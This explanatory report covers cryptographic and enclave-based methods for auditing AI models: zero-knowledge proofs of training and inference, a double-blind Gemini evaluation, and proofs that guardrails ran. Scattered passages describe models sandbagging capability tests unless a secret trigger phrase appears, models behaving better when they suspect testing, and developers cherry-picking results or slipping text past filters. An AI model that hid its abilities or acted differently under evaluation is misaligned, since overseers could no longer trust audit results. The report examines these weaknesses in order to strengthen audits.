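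Cankaya argues that the inspectors still have one advantage, because a state that wants to cheat and stay in the treaty must evade every check, while the inspectors need to catch it only once. That deters cheating only if both sides agree on what counts as being caught. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the treaty, but if they accept every excuse, states can cheat safely. A domestic regulator can demand the records and investigate, but rival states would have to negotiate an investigation procedure in advance. Cankaya leaves the design of that procedure as an open question.

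## Zero-knowledge audits of a model and its training data

People want to know what a model can do and what it learned from, not only how much compute went into it. A photographer might ask whether a company trained on her pictures, and a health regulator might ask whether a model recognises skin diseases as well as its maker claims. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, a protocol for answering such questions with zero-knowledge proofs.

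### ZkAudit

ZkAudit begins with the training data and ends with a specific question.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every item in its dataset.
2. Public randomness, or a Merkle root of those commitments, fixes the order in which the model sees the items. If developers could choose the order, they could use it to plant hidden behaviour.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model, and proves each training step.
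4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An outsider proposes an audit in the form of a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs it on the committed files and publishes the answer with a proof.

The developer can refuse a program that would give too much away, such as one that prints the training data.

For the copyright audit, the developer converts each training picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and proves that none of these lists is close to the one for the copyright holder's picture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did this for an image classifier fine-tuned on 1,020 pictures of flowers, at a cost of $108 in rented computing, or about ten cents a picture. The $108 seems to exclude the proof of training, which cost at least $282 for a model within 1% of normal accuracy.

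The censorship audit is for someone who suspects that a recommendation system is suppressing a particular film or post. The developer runs the committed model on a random sample of other items and proves where the suspect item ranks among them. For a small film recommender, finding the rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost 42 cents. Narrowing this to 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Another audit measured how the recommendations would change if the developer altered the inputs or settings. It required proofs of two training runs and cost $8,456.

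Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that this last figure is only 0.07% of the average cost of auditing the accounts of a company in the S&P 500. The comparison somewhat favors their method because the models were small. The recommender covered fewer than 4,000 films, and the largest image classifiers had about 3.5 million parameters. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 16 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At ten cents a document, a copyright audit would cost $1.6 billion. The developer could probably reuse much of that work for the next copyright holder, and proof systems have become faster since 2024, but the method was far from practical for a large language model.

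Researchers have since worked on the two halves of ZkAudit separately. Some have tried to prove larger training runs, which still takes a great deal of computation. Others have focused on proving inference, the use of a finished model. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, which shares four authors with ZkAudit, had already done this for realistic image classifiers, and newer systems do it for language models.

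### Committing to the model before seeing the test

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that proves how well a finished language model does on an auditor's test but does not include a proof of training.

1. The auditor fixes the measure and the range of acceptable results.
2. The laboratory fixes the program that will compute the measure, and commits to the model's weights.
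3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences and send them to the laboratory.
4. The laboratory runs the model on them and returns the result with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the result is in the range.

The default measure is the model's loss at predicting the next token. For each token in the test, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which raises the typical probability of the right token from about 27% to 37%. The same training increased the loss on ordinary text from 1.19 to 1.63, so an auditor might want to test both.

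The auditor can also choose other measures. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people is a simple test of fairness. The loss on a set of model refusals indicates how readily the model refuses.

Under this protocol, the laboratory commits to the model's weights before it receives the test sequences. Otherwise, it could train the model on them until the model predicted them almost perfectly. If the laboratory trains on the sequences after committing, the new weights won't match the commitment.

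This only works with fresh sequences. After one audit, the laboratory has seen the test and can train its next model on it. If the auditor takes the sequences from a public benchmark, the laboratory may have trained on them before it made the commitment. The laboratory could also commit to ten versions of a model, request ten audits and advertise the best result. To prevent this, the auditor could publish every commitment it receives and count abandoned audits as failures.

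A laboratory can also prepare for an audit without knowing the questions. If it expects a test of dangerous biological knowledge, it could train the model to do badly on the whole subject unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The auditor's questions wouldn't contain the phrase, so the model would score low, and the proof of that score would be valid.

### How the proof checks the calculation

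Liang and colleagues check the model's matrix products with sumcheck, a method from around 1990 that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point.

Suppose the model multiplies the row (1, 2) by the column (5, 7), which gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The laboratory replaces each pair of numbers with a straight line. The line x(t) = 1 + t equals 1 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1, and w(t) = 5 + 2t equals 5 and 7 at the same points. Multiplying the two lines gives the curve

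g(t) = 5 + 7t + 2t²,

and g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. The laboratory sends the auditor this curve. The auditor checks that it gives 19 and then picks a random t, say 10. The curve gives g(10) = 275, which has to match x(10) × w(10) = 11 × 25 = 275.

If the laboratory claimed that the answer was 20, it would have to send a different curve, such as 5 + 8t + 2t². That curve gives 285 at t = 10, so the auditor rejects it. Two different curves of this kind can agree at no more than two values of t, and the auditor picks t from about 2^255 possible values.

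The auditor can't calculate w(10) itself because the weights 5 and 7 are secret, so the protocol uses a type of commitment that lets the laboratory prove the value of w(10) without revealing the weights. Random masks also disguise the curve, which would otherwise leak information. A row of 16,384 numbers takes 14 rounds instead of one. An initial random weighting, similar to the one in Freivalds' algorithm, combines all the rows and columns, so a single run of sumcheck covers the whole matrix product.

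Between these products, the model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are expensive to prove using only additions and multiplications. For these, the auditor builds a public table of correct input-output pairs, and the laboratory proves that every pair it used is in the table. It first combines each pair into one number. If the table then contains 7, 8 and 9, and the laboratory used 7 twice and 9 once, it proves that

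1/(β + 7) + 1/(β + 7) + 1/(β + 9) = 2/(β + 7) + 0/(β + 8) + 1/(β + 9)

for a random β. If it had used a pair that combined to 10, the left side would contain 1/(β + 10), and no set of counts on the right could match it except at a few unlucky values of β.

The model needs exponentials for softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Exponentials cover too wide a range for one lookup table, so the laboratory splits each input into digits, looks up each digit separately and multiplies the results. This works because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

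The proof links these checks, starting from the final loss and working backwards. Each check turns a claim about a layer's output into claims about its weights and its input, which is the output of the layer below. In the end, the only remaining claims are about the committed weights and the auditor's own text. Liang and colleagues calculate that a false result has about a 1 in 2^127 chance of passing.

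### What it costs

On one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, proving the calculations for a 512-token sequence takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The laboratory also has to commit to the weights once, which takes about two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

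Liang and colleagues calculated these times without running a complete audit. They timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results. They had the GPU to themselves. When other people were using it too, the same work sometimes took up to 70 times as long.

A test needs many sequences. At 131 seconds each, 500 sequences would take one GPU about 18 hours, and ten GPUs could finish in under two hours. A laboratory can afford this. A score on 500 right-or-wrong questions would still have a margin of error of up to about four percentage points.

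The 18 hours covers only reading a given text, but most current tests require the model to write something. A model writes one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Proving every pass separately for a 200-token answer would take more than seven hours per question. Xia and colleagues describe newer systems, including DeepProve and zkAgent, that avoid this by proving a whole generated sequence at once.

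Long answers would still be a problem for zkLLMPoT. Attention compares tokens with each other, so going from 512 to 16,384 tokens multiplies the number of comparisons by 1,024. In the slowest of the smaller models, softmax alone takes roughly 35 seconds at 512 tokens. If the time grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, softmax would take about ten hours at 16,384 tokens, a length that is not unusual for a model that reasons before answering.

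*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved inference for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The Israeli startup Attestable has published the fastest figures for proving inference on a larger model. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, three mathematicians founded the company in 2025 to let companies and governments verify what happens inside AI systems.

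| System | Model | Reported proving time or speed | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per pass | about 1.5 | server CPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | 1.4 | server CPU |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 2.6 | A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 3.9 | A100 GPU |
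| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | 53 | H100 GPU |

Xia and colleagues, who collected most of these figures, warn against comparing them directly, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and much else. The rate for zkGPT also assumes an input of 32 tokens, a length they inferred from the size of its matrices.

At Attestable's speed, 500 sequences of 512 tokens would take about 80 minutes. zkLLMPoT takes 18 hours with a model less than half as large. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the August 2026 launch, lists several reasons for caution. Attestable called the results "alpha", limited sequences to 16,000 tokens, and had not named its proof system or published an analysis of its soundness. Outsiders also could not rerun the benchmark.

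Most of these systems still can't handle much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* presents a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but gives proving times only for individual components. On a desktop computer's CPU, one matrix product for a 24-token input took about 57 hours, though the matrix contained only 3.7 million weights. Proofs about the weights took about 95% of that time, and the paper suggests reusing them for later inputs. Reusing them would need care, because they depend on a random number that the laboratory mustn't know in advance. According to the paper, a GPU version should be faster by several orders of magnitude.

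Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to produce such proofs, is now working on them. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that would let a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Anthropic mentions uses in consumer products, internal security, and checking compliance with rules that slow AI development.

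### An exact proof about a rounded copy

Like most of these systems, zkLLMPoT works with whole numbers, so it proves the result for a rounded copy of the model. Careless rounding can ruin a calculation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example in which softmax should produce 1/3 and 2/3 by dividing 0.5 and 1 by their sum. With three decimal places, the system stores these numbers as 500 and 1,000, and their sum as 1,500. Dividing and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 and 1, which stand for 0 and 0.001. Multiplying 500 and 1,000 by another 1,000 before dividing fixes this, giving 333 and 667.

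With fixes like this, ZkAudit's image classifiers lost only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. But storing numbers with three more binary digits for greater precision increased the time to prove one training step on one picture from 48 seconds to 328.

Rounding probably matters little for an average loss, since zkLLMPoT's rounding errors are much smaller than the differences of around 0.3 that Liang and colleagues want to detect. It could matter more for individual answers. If a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry", a tiny rounding error can decide whether it helps with a dangerous request.

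A more basic problem is that the laboratory commits to a rounded, whole-number copy, and nothing in the protocol shows that this copy comes from the model it sells. The laboratory could avoid the mismatch by running the whole-number version for its customers too. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that small language models give very similar outputs with 12-bit whole numbers. Even if the laboratory did this, the auditor would need separate evidence that customers get the whole-number version.

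The protocol also reveals things that a laboratory or an auditor may want to keep secret. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. The laboratory sees all the test sequences. Showing the laboratory the questions is acceptable for a test of general ability if the auditor can easily write new ones, but not for a test about biological weapons whose questions are dangerous to share.

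zkLLMPoT doesn't prove anything about how the laboratory trained the model, even though "PoT" stands for proof of training. The laboratory could have copied the weights from a competitor and still pass. Nor is the model guaranteed to be as large as its architecture suggests. Xia and colleagues mention an attack in which a provider chooses weights that reduce a large model's calculation to that of a much smaller one. This is fairly harmless for a test score, because the smaller model still has to pass the test, but it would matter to a customer who is paying for a large model.

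### What a proof about training data leaves out

A laboratory can commit to a clean dataset and then train on a different one. ZkAudit's proof of training prevents this by requiring every change to the weights to come from the committed data. The proof doesn't cover the starting weights, however. The flower classifier started from an existing image model, and the copyright audit covered the 1,020 flower pictures but not the photographs used to train that model. Starting from random weights would solve this, but the laboratory would then have to prove the entire training run.

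Even a complete list of training data doesn't settle whether using it was lawful. The copyright audit measures similarity, so someone has to set a limit on how much is acceptable. A strict limit would flag pictures the company had licensed, and a loose one would miss altered copies. Neither limit would reflect the law on what a company may use without permission.

A proof about a dataset's contents can also leave out where the data came from. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on pirated books, has it write a million textbooks, and then trains a second model only on those textbooks. The laboratory could truthfully prove that the second model's dataset contains no pirated book. A regulator concerned about the pirated books would also need to know how the textbooks were produced, which the commitment to them does not record.

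Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in ZkAudit. It doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the dataset, because a developer can train on poisoned data and still produce a valid proof of the training. They also note that an audit of a social network needs separate proof that the posts and user records come from the real database. Otherwise, the company could pass a fairness audit by running the real model on doctored records.

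Liang and colleagues' protocol lets an auditor look for training data without a list of it. An author could ask the auditor to measure the model's loss on a passage from her book. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the passage. But the model may also predict the passage well because her style is predictable, so the result would be more convincing if the auditor also tested her unpublished writing. The auditor chooses the passages after the laboratory has committed to the weights, so the laboratory can't train the model to forget just those passages.

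A low loss on a text could justify a demand to inspect the dataset, though it wouldn't show where the laboratory got the text. The model might have learned a famous passage from reviews that quote it. A high loss wouldn't prove that the laboratory left the text out of the dataset, because models memorise only some of their training data.

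## The double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

Unlike a zero-knowledge audit, a test inside an enclave can be double-blind, meaning the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind and several partners had run the first such test on a commercial model.

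The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. It was more than a year old, since Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates its preview to June 2025, although Google calls it "frontier class". According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested it first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it next.

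AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

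Questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to its developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but a forgotten log file could still end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the pilot, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

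### From an agreement to a result

The procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. The developer prepares the weights and the program that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the testing program.
2. One of them rents an enclave with a GPU. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks which software it has loaded.
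4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its secret files, with the right format and invented contents. The other side writes its code against the mock.
5. Both sides send their real files and code over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on, and shuts down.

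PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, handles the uploads and approvals. In the pilot it ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, attached to an Intel processor, in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves. According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators never saw the weights.

Gemini's results are still not public. The technical paper doesn't give the scores, the number of prompts or the price, and its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing results from any part of AILuminate except its official test, which may be why the paper gives no scores. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets at stake, but it provides no evidence about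 Gemini's safety.

### Approving code that the other side wants to hide

An attestation identifies a program by its hash but doesn't show what the program does, so each side still has to find out what the other's program would do with its secrets. Google's program could copy the evaluator's questions to a file for Google to read later, and the evaluator's program could output the weights as if they were a test result. Each side could read the other's code to check, but the code that runs the model reveals its architecture, and the testing code may reveal how the evaluator looks for problems.

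Trask and colleagues propose a way to approve code that is partly blacked out. Before the other side reviews it, a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list includes multiplying two matrices but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can't tell what the hidden code calculates, but knows that it can't send the questions anywhere.

The agreed outputs can still leak secrets. If the evaluator receives only an average score stored in 32 bits, its hidden code can leak at most 32 bits of the weights per test. Thousands of long answers could leak far more. The questions are at less risk, since Google received no answers in which its program could have hidden them.

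The pilot didn't fully use this method. The program that ran Gemini relies on Google's own functions that aren't in any open-source library, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts, which Google had told it in advance and it had accepted. However, the program communicated with the rest of the enclave through a type of connection that works only between programs on the same machine, which would make an accidental leak less likely.

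The operating system had a similar gap. An administrator who can log in remotely could change the test after the attestation, so an enclave needs a version with remote login switched off. Google publishes the source code for its version and the expected measurement. If the build were fully reproducible, anyone could compile the source and compare measurements, and one honest person with a different result would be enough to expose a substitution. But Google's build process uses private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce the build exactly, although someone outside Google has validated the process.

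### Google's model on Google's cloud

An enclave normally protects a customer from the company that owns the computer. Trask and colleagues explain that this protection should hold unless the company colludes with the chip maker. In the pilot, the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions owned the computer.

| Part of the test | Who supplied or controlled it |
|---|---|
| Model and the program that runs it | Google |
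| Servers and data centre | Google |
| Enclave's operating system | Google |
| Service that signs and checks attestations | Google |
| Processor with memory encryption | Intel |
| GPU | NVIDIA |
| Upload and approval software | OpenMined |
| Prompts | MLCommons and the Singapore institute |
| Grading of the AILuminate answers | AVERI |

Google's weights were well protected because they stayed on Google's own servers, but the prompts had weaker protection. Trask and colleagues describe a design that doesn't rely on a central verification service, but they acknowledge that the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. Google could in principle have signed a false attestation without Intel's help. It also had physical access to the server, which allows other attacks, such as extracting the keys that sign attestations.

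Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This seems right if the concern is an ordinary employee or a forgotten log file, but it is too strong for a company determined to cheat. Google had little reason to cheat, since stealing a set of safety prompts would have gained it almost nothing and could have ruined its cloud business. The main purpose was to keep the prompts out of future training data, where they often end up by accident, so the protection was probably good enough.

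This arrangement would be less adequate if a regulator used the score to decide whether Google could release a model. The evaluator would then want to use an enclave on another company's cloud and check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself. Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre, where they would be protected by the same technology that it asks evaluators to trust. Whether Google was willing to do this would be a good test of its confidence in enclaves.

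*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests another possibility, which is to repeat the test on enclaves from several makers. A regulator who trusts any one of the makers could then trust the score. But every enclave would hold a copy of the weights and questions, so a flaw in any one enclave could expose both.

### The rehearsal with GPT-2

The 2024 rehearsal for the pilot was better arranged in this respect. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that OpenMined, Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither the developer nor the evaluator. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestations.

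The test had no real secrets to protect. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 71 seconds of that, about 4%. Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

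In 2026, the slowest steps were still the ones done by people. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review delayed the Gemini pilot more than computing did. Repeat tests should need less of some of this work. Once an evaluator has approved a program, an attestation can show that the next test uses the same program, so the two sides need to review only what has changed.

*Cove*, an open-source framework, is designed to make more of an audit reusable. Earlier systems use a custom protocol for each kind of audit, so the parties must re-establish trust in the whole arrangement whenever it changes. Cove splits an audit into steps, each with its own attestation, that the parties can combine in different ways. For example, one enclave might run a benchmark on a model, and another might answer users' questions only if its model has an attested score. The working version uses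 Intel enclaves and has run a confidential benchmark from start to finish.

### What an enclave adds to the bill

The cost of an attested test depends mostly on whether it can use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype in 2025 on Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary server processors. They used the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and compressed each weight to 4 bits so that the model would fit in memory.

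| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, CPU with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Compressed model, CPU without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Uncompressed model, GPU without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the CPU enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. The paper's summary gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that is for the CPU without an enclave. Adding the enclave multiplied the price by only 2.2, mainly because it required renting a machine twice as large.

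Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of this overhead. For the H100, which the Gemini pilot used, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical queries. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has since tested a far larger model, GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%. They wrote for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells such services.

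Results for Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, conflict. As of June, Tinfoil (2026) had found no public measurements. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) have since measured an overhead in the low single digits on the B200 if the software is set up correctly. But on the faster B300, Phala, another enclave company, found that models generated text 13–22% more slowly, and up to 25% more slowly for mixture-of-experts models.

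Phala also reports that the percentage slowdown grows as GPUs get faster. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in an enclave, but encrypting data on its way to and from the main processor takes extra time. If a task takes 90 milliseconds and encryption adds 9, the slowdown is 10%. On a GPU that does the same task in 30 milliseconds, those 9 milliseconds are a 30% slowdown.

Even a 25% slowdown would matter little in an audit. An evaluator who runs a few thousand prompts would just wait a little longer, while a company that serves millions of users would need many more GPUs to compensate.

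### Measuring what happens inside the model

AVERI and the Singapore institute tested Gemini through black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current third-party evaluations. But the answers may not reveal what a model can do. For example, a model trained not to explain how to make a toxin might still do so if someone found the right prompt or retrained it slightly.

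Pour Demain's design also lets the auditor record the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers, or alter them and observe how the answers change. In a mixture-of-experts model, the auditor can also record which sub-networks handle each token. The weights stay in the enclave, and a control layer restricts and monitors everything that leaves it.

That control layer is necessary because activations can reveal the weights. Suppose part of a model layer multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. If the auditor records that the inputs 1 and 1 produce 7, and that 1 and 2 produce 10, the weights must be 4 and 3. A real layer may have 16,384 inputs, but an auditor who exported enough exact recordings could solve for its weights in the same way. A safer system would export summaries instead, such as how accurately the activations predict whether the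 model is about to refuse a request.

The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% with the recording tools on, compared with 6.7% with them off. McCann-Sayles and Verma traced this to how the main processor controls the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally, the software saves the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. The tools have to interrupt the sequence to copy out activations, so the processor sends the instructions one at a time, and in an enclave each exchange with the GPU takes longer.

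These percentages measure the delay that the enclave adds to the same set-up, and exclude the delay from the tools. For another model, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tools, about three and a half times as long. Adding the enclave raised the time by a further 38%, to 2.168 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that better tools could avoid much of the slowdown by interrupting only the layers that the auditor wants to examine.

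Deciding what the auditor may take out of the enclave is probably the harder problem. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar design, describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface that would give auditors useful signals without revealing the weights still needs to be built and tested. An evaluator also has to persuade a developer to allow such an evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests that privacy-preserving tools could make the deepest level, which includes a model's internals, suitable for more models.

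### A true score and a true finding

An enclave can show that a particular set of weights got a certain score on a given test. But a regulator may want to know whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and even a genuine score can be misleading about that.

The test may be too easy. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, but someone with bad intentions might pretend to be a nurse or spread a request over twenty innocent-looking questions. A model that recognises only obvious requests would do well on the benchmark but miss these disguised ones.

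The result also depends on which prompts happen to be sampled. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 randomly chosen prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 0.6% of similar prompts. A service that receives a million such requests could therefore still give up to about 6,000 harmful answers.

The attestation may also cover a slightly different model. Schnabl and colleagues' system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the original. In their tests, the two models produced toxic answers at almost the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one answer in 500 prompts. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%. A genuine score for the compressed model could therefore mislead a regulator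 checking whether the original was below some limit on dangerous knowledge. The Gemini pilot avoided this problem by using uncompressed weights.

Developers can also prepare a model for the audit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to behave safely, or to hide its abilities, on those questions alone. Double-blind testing prevents this, but the developer usually still knows the subject of the test. Anyone can train a model on AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts. The model may become safer, or it may learn to refuse only requests that are worded like the practice prompts. Testing with the private prompts might not reveal which has happened, because they resemble the practice prompts.

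Secret questions don't stop a developer from publishing only its best result either. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that did this with 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes each result in a public log, which would make weaker results much harder to hide.

Another weakness is limited elicitation, which means the evaluator doesn't, or isn't allowed to, try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in a hundred attempts at the same request. An evaluator who asks once will almost certainly miss it. Someone who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of getting a harmful answer, if the attempts are independent. A thorough evaluator would also give the model tools, let it work on a problem for hours, and perhaps train it further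 on the subject.

Double approval could make this worse. Good testers improvise, using each answer to decide what to try next. If every new idea requires new code and another round of approval, they may settle for a fixed list of questions. The two sides could reduce the problem by approving a program that lets the evaluator type in new prompts during the test, up to some limit. New tools or further training would still need the developer's agreement.

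Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases.

Whether users get the tested model at all is a separate matter, which depends on evidence from the servers that answer them.

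### Judging a test that nobody else can read

When a benchmark is public, other researchers can find wrong answers in the marking scheme, duplicated questions, or questions that are too easy. They can't check a secret test this way. AVERI graded Gemini's answers using criteria from MLCommons working groups in which its representatives took part. This isn't improper, since experts on a subject often help write its standards. But outsiders haven't seen the prompts or the answers, so they can't judge how strict the grading was.

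An evaluator could publish some of the questions after the test. Before the test, it would publish the root of a Merkle tree containing all the questions and the marking scheme. Afterwards, a public random draw would pick, say, 20 of 1,000 questions to publish. Anyone could check that these belonged to the original test and judge their quality, while the other 980 remained secret. If 10% of the questions were badly flawed, a sample of 20 would include at least one flawed question about 88% of the time. The evaluator would have to replace the 20 published questions before the next test.

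Public practice prompts also help, because they show what kinds of questions the test contains. Outsiders have to trust that the private prompts are similar, but they can compare a model's scores on the two halves. If the model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those prompts, or the private half is harder.

Neither approach works for a test about biological weapons, where publishing even 20 good questions could be dangerous. Another evaluator could review the questions in private. Evaluators might arrange this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026), whose ten members include Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. A biologist at one government institute could read another institute's questions and publish an opinion on how difficult they are.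 This would work less well for the Singapore institute's prompts, because a reviewer in London may not know what causes harm in Singapore.

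## Proving that safeguards run in deployment

A good test result doesn't show that a laboratory's safety filter is switched on for the public, or that the public gets the model that passed. Users see only the answers, so they have to take the provider's word for both. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and act on someone's behalf, such as a bot that answers messages on Telegram. The system lets an agent's developer show users that a reply went through a particular filter, or guardrail, while keeping the agent's prompts secret.

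### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

1. The developer puts an open-source filter inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into an enclave. The hardware measures the wrapper and the filter together.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. When a user sends a request, the wrapper runs the filter on the agent's inputs, its use of tools and its reply.
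4. The wrapper hashes the request and the reply together. The enclave signs an attestation containing this hash and the measurement.
5. The user works out the expected measurement from the open-source code, hashes their own copy of the request and reply, and compares both with the attestation.

If the developer changes a line of the filter, the measurement no longer matches, and if they edit the reply afterwards, the other hash doesn't match. Jin and colleagues tried both and also altered random bytes of the attestation, and the checks caught all 210 attempts.

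They tested the system on Amazon's enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The enclave made the filters and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Signing took another tenth of a second, and checking the signature took five milliseconds. The enclave also needed a larger server, which costs about $140 a month instead of $8. None of this seems prohibitive for a chatbot with human users.

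The cost is low partly because the enclave contained no large model. The wrapper sent text over the internet to the agent's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and to Llama Guard. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from a certain address, but it can't show which model produced the verdict. Running Llama Guard inside the enclave would close this gap, but would need much more powerful hardware.

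### A filter can run and still fail

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A fact-checking filter missed 19% of the false statements. Every reply that these safeguards wrongly let through could have carried a valid proof that the safeguard had run.

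A dishonest developer can also defeat the filter. It has to be open source so that users can check its measurement, so the developer can practise on a copy until some misleading text gets through. A financial news bot could give bad advice this way and attach a proof to it. The unmeasured agent runs in the same enclave as the filter and might bypass it if it can execute commands there, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not code.

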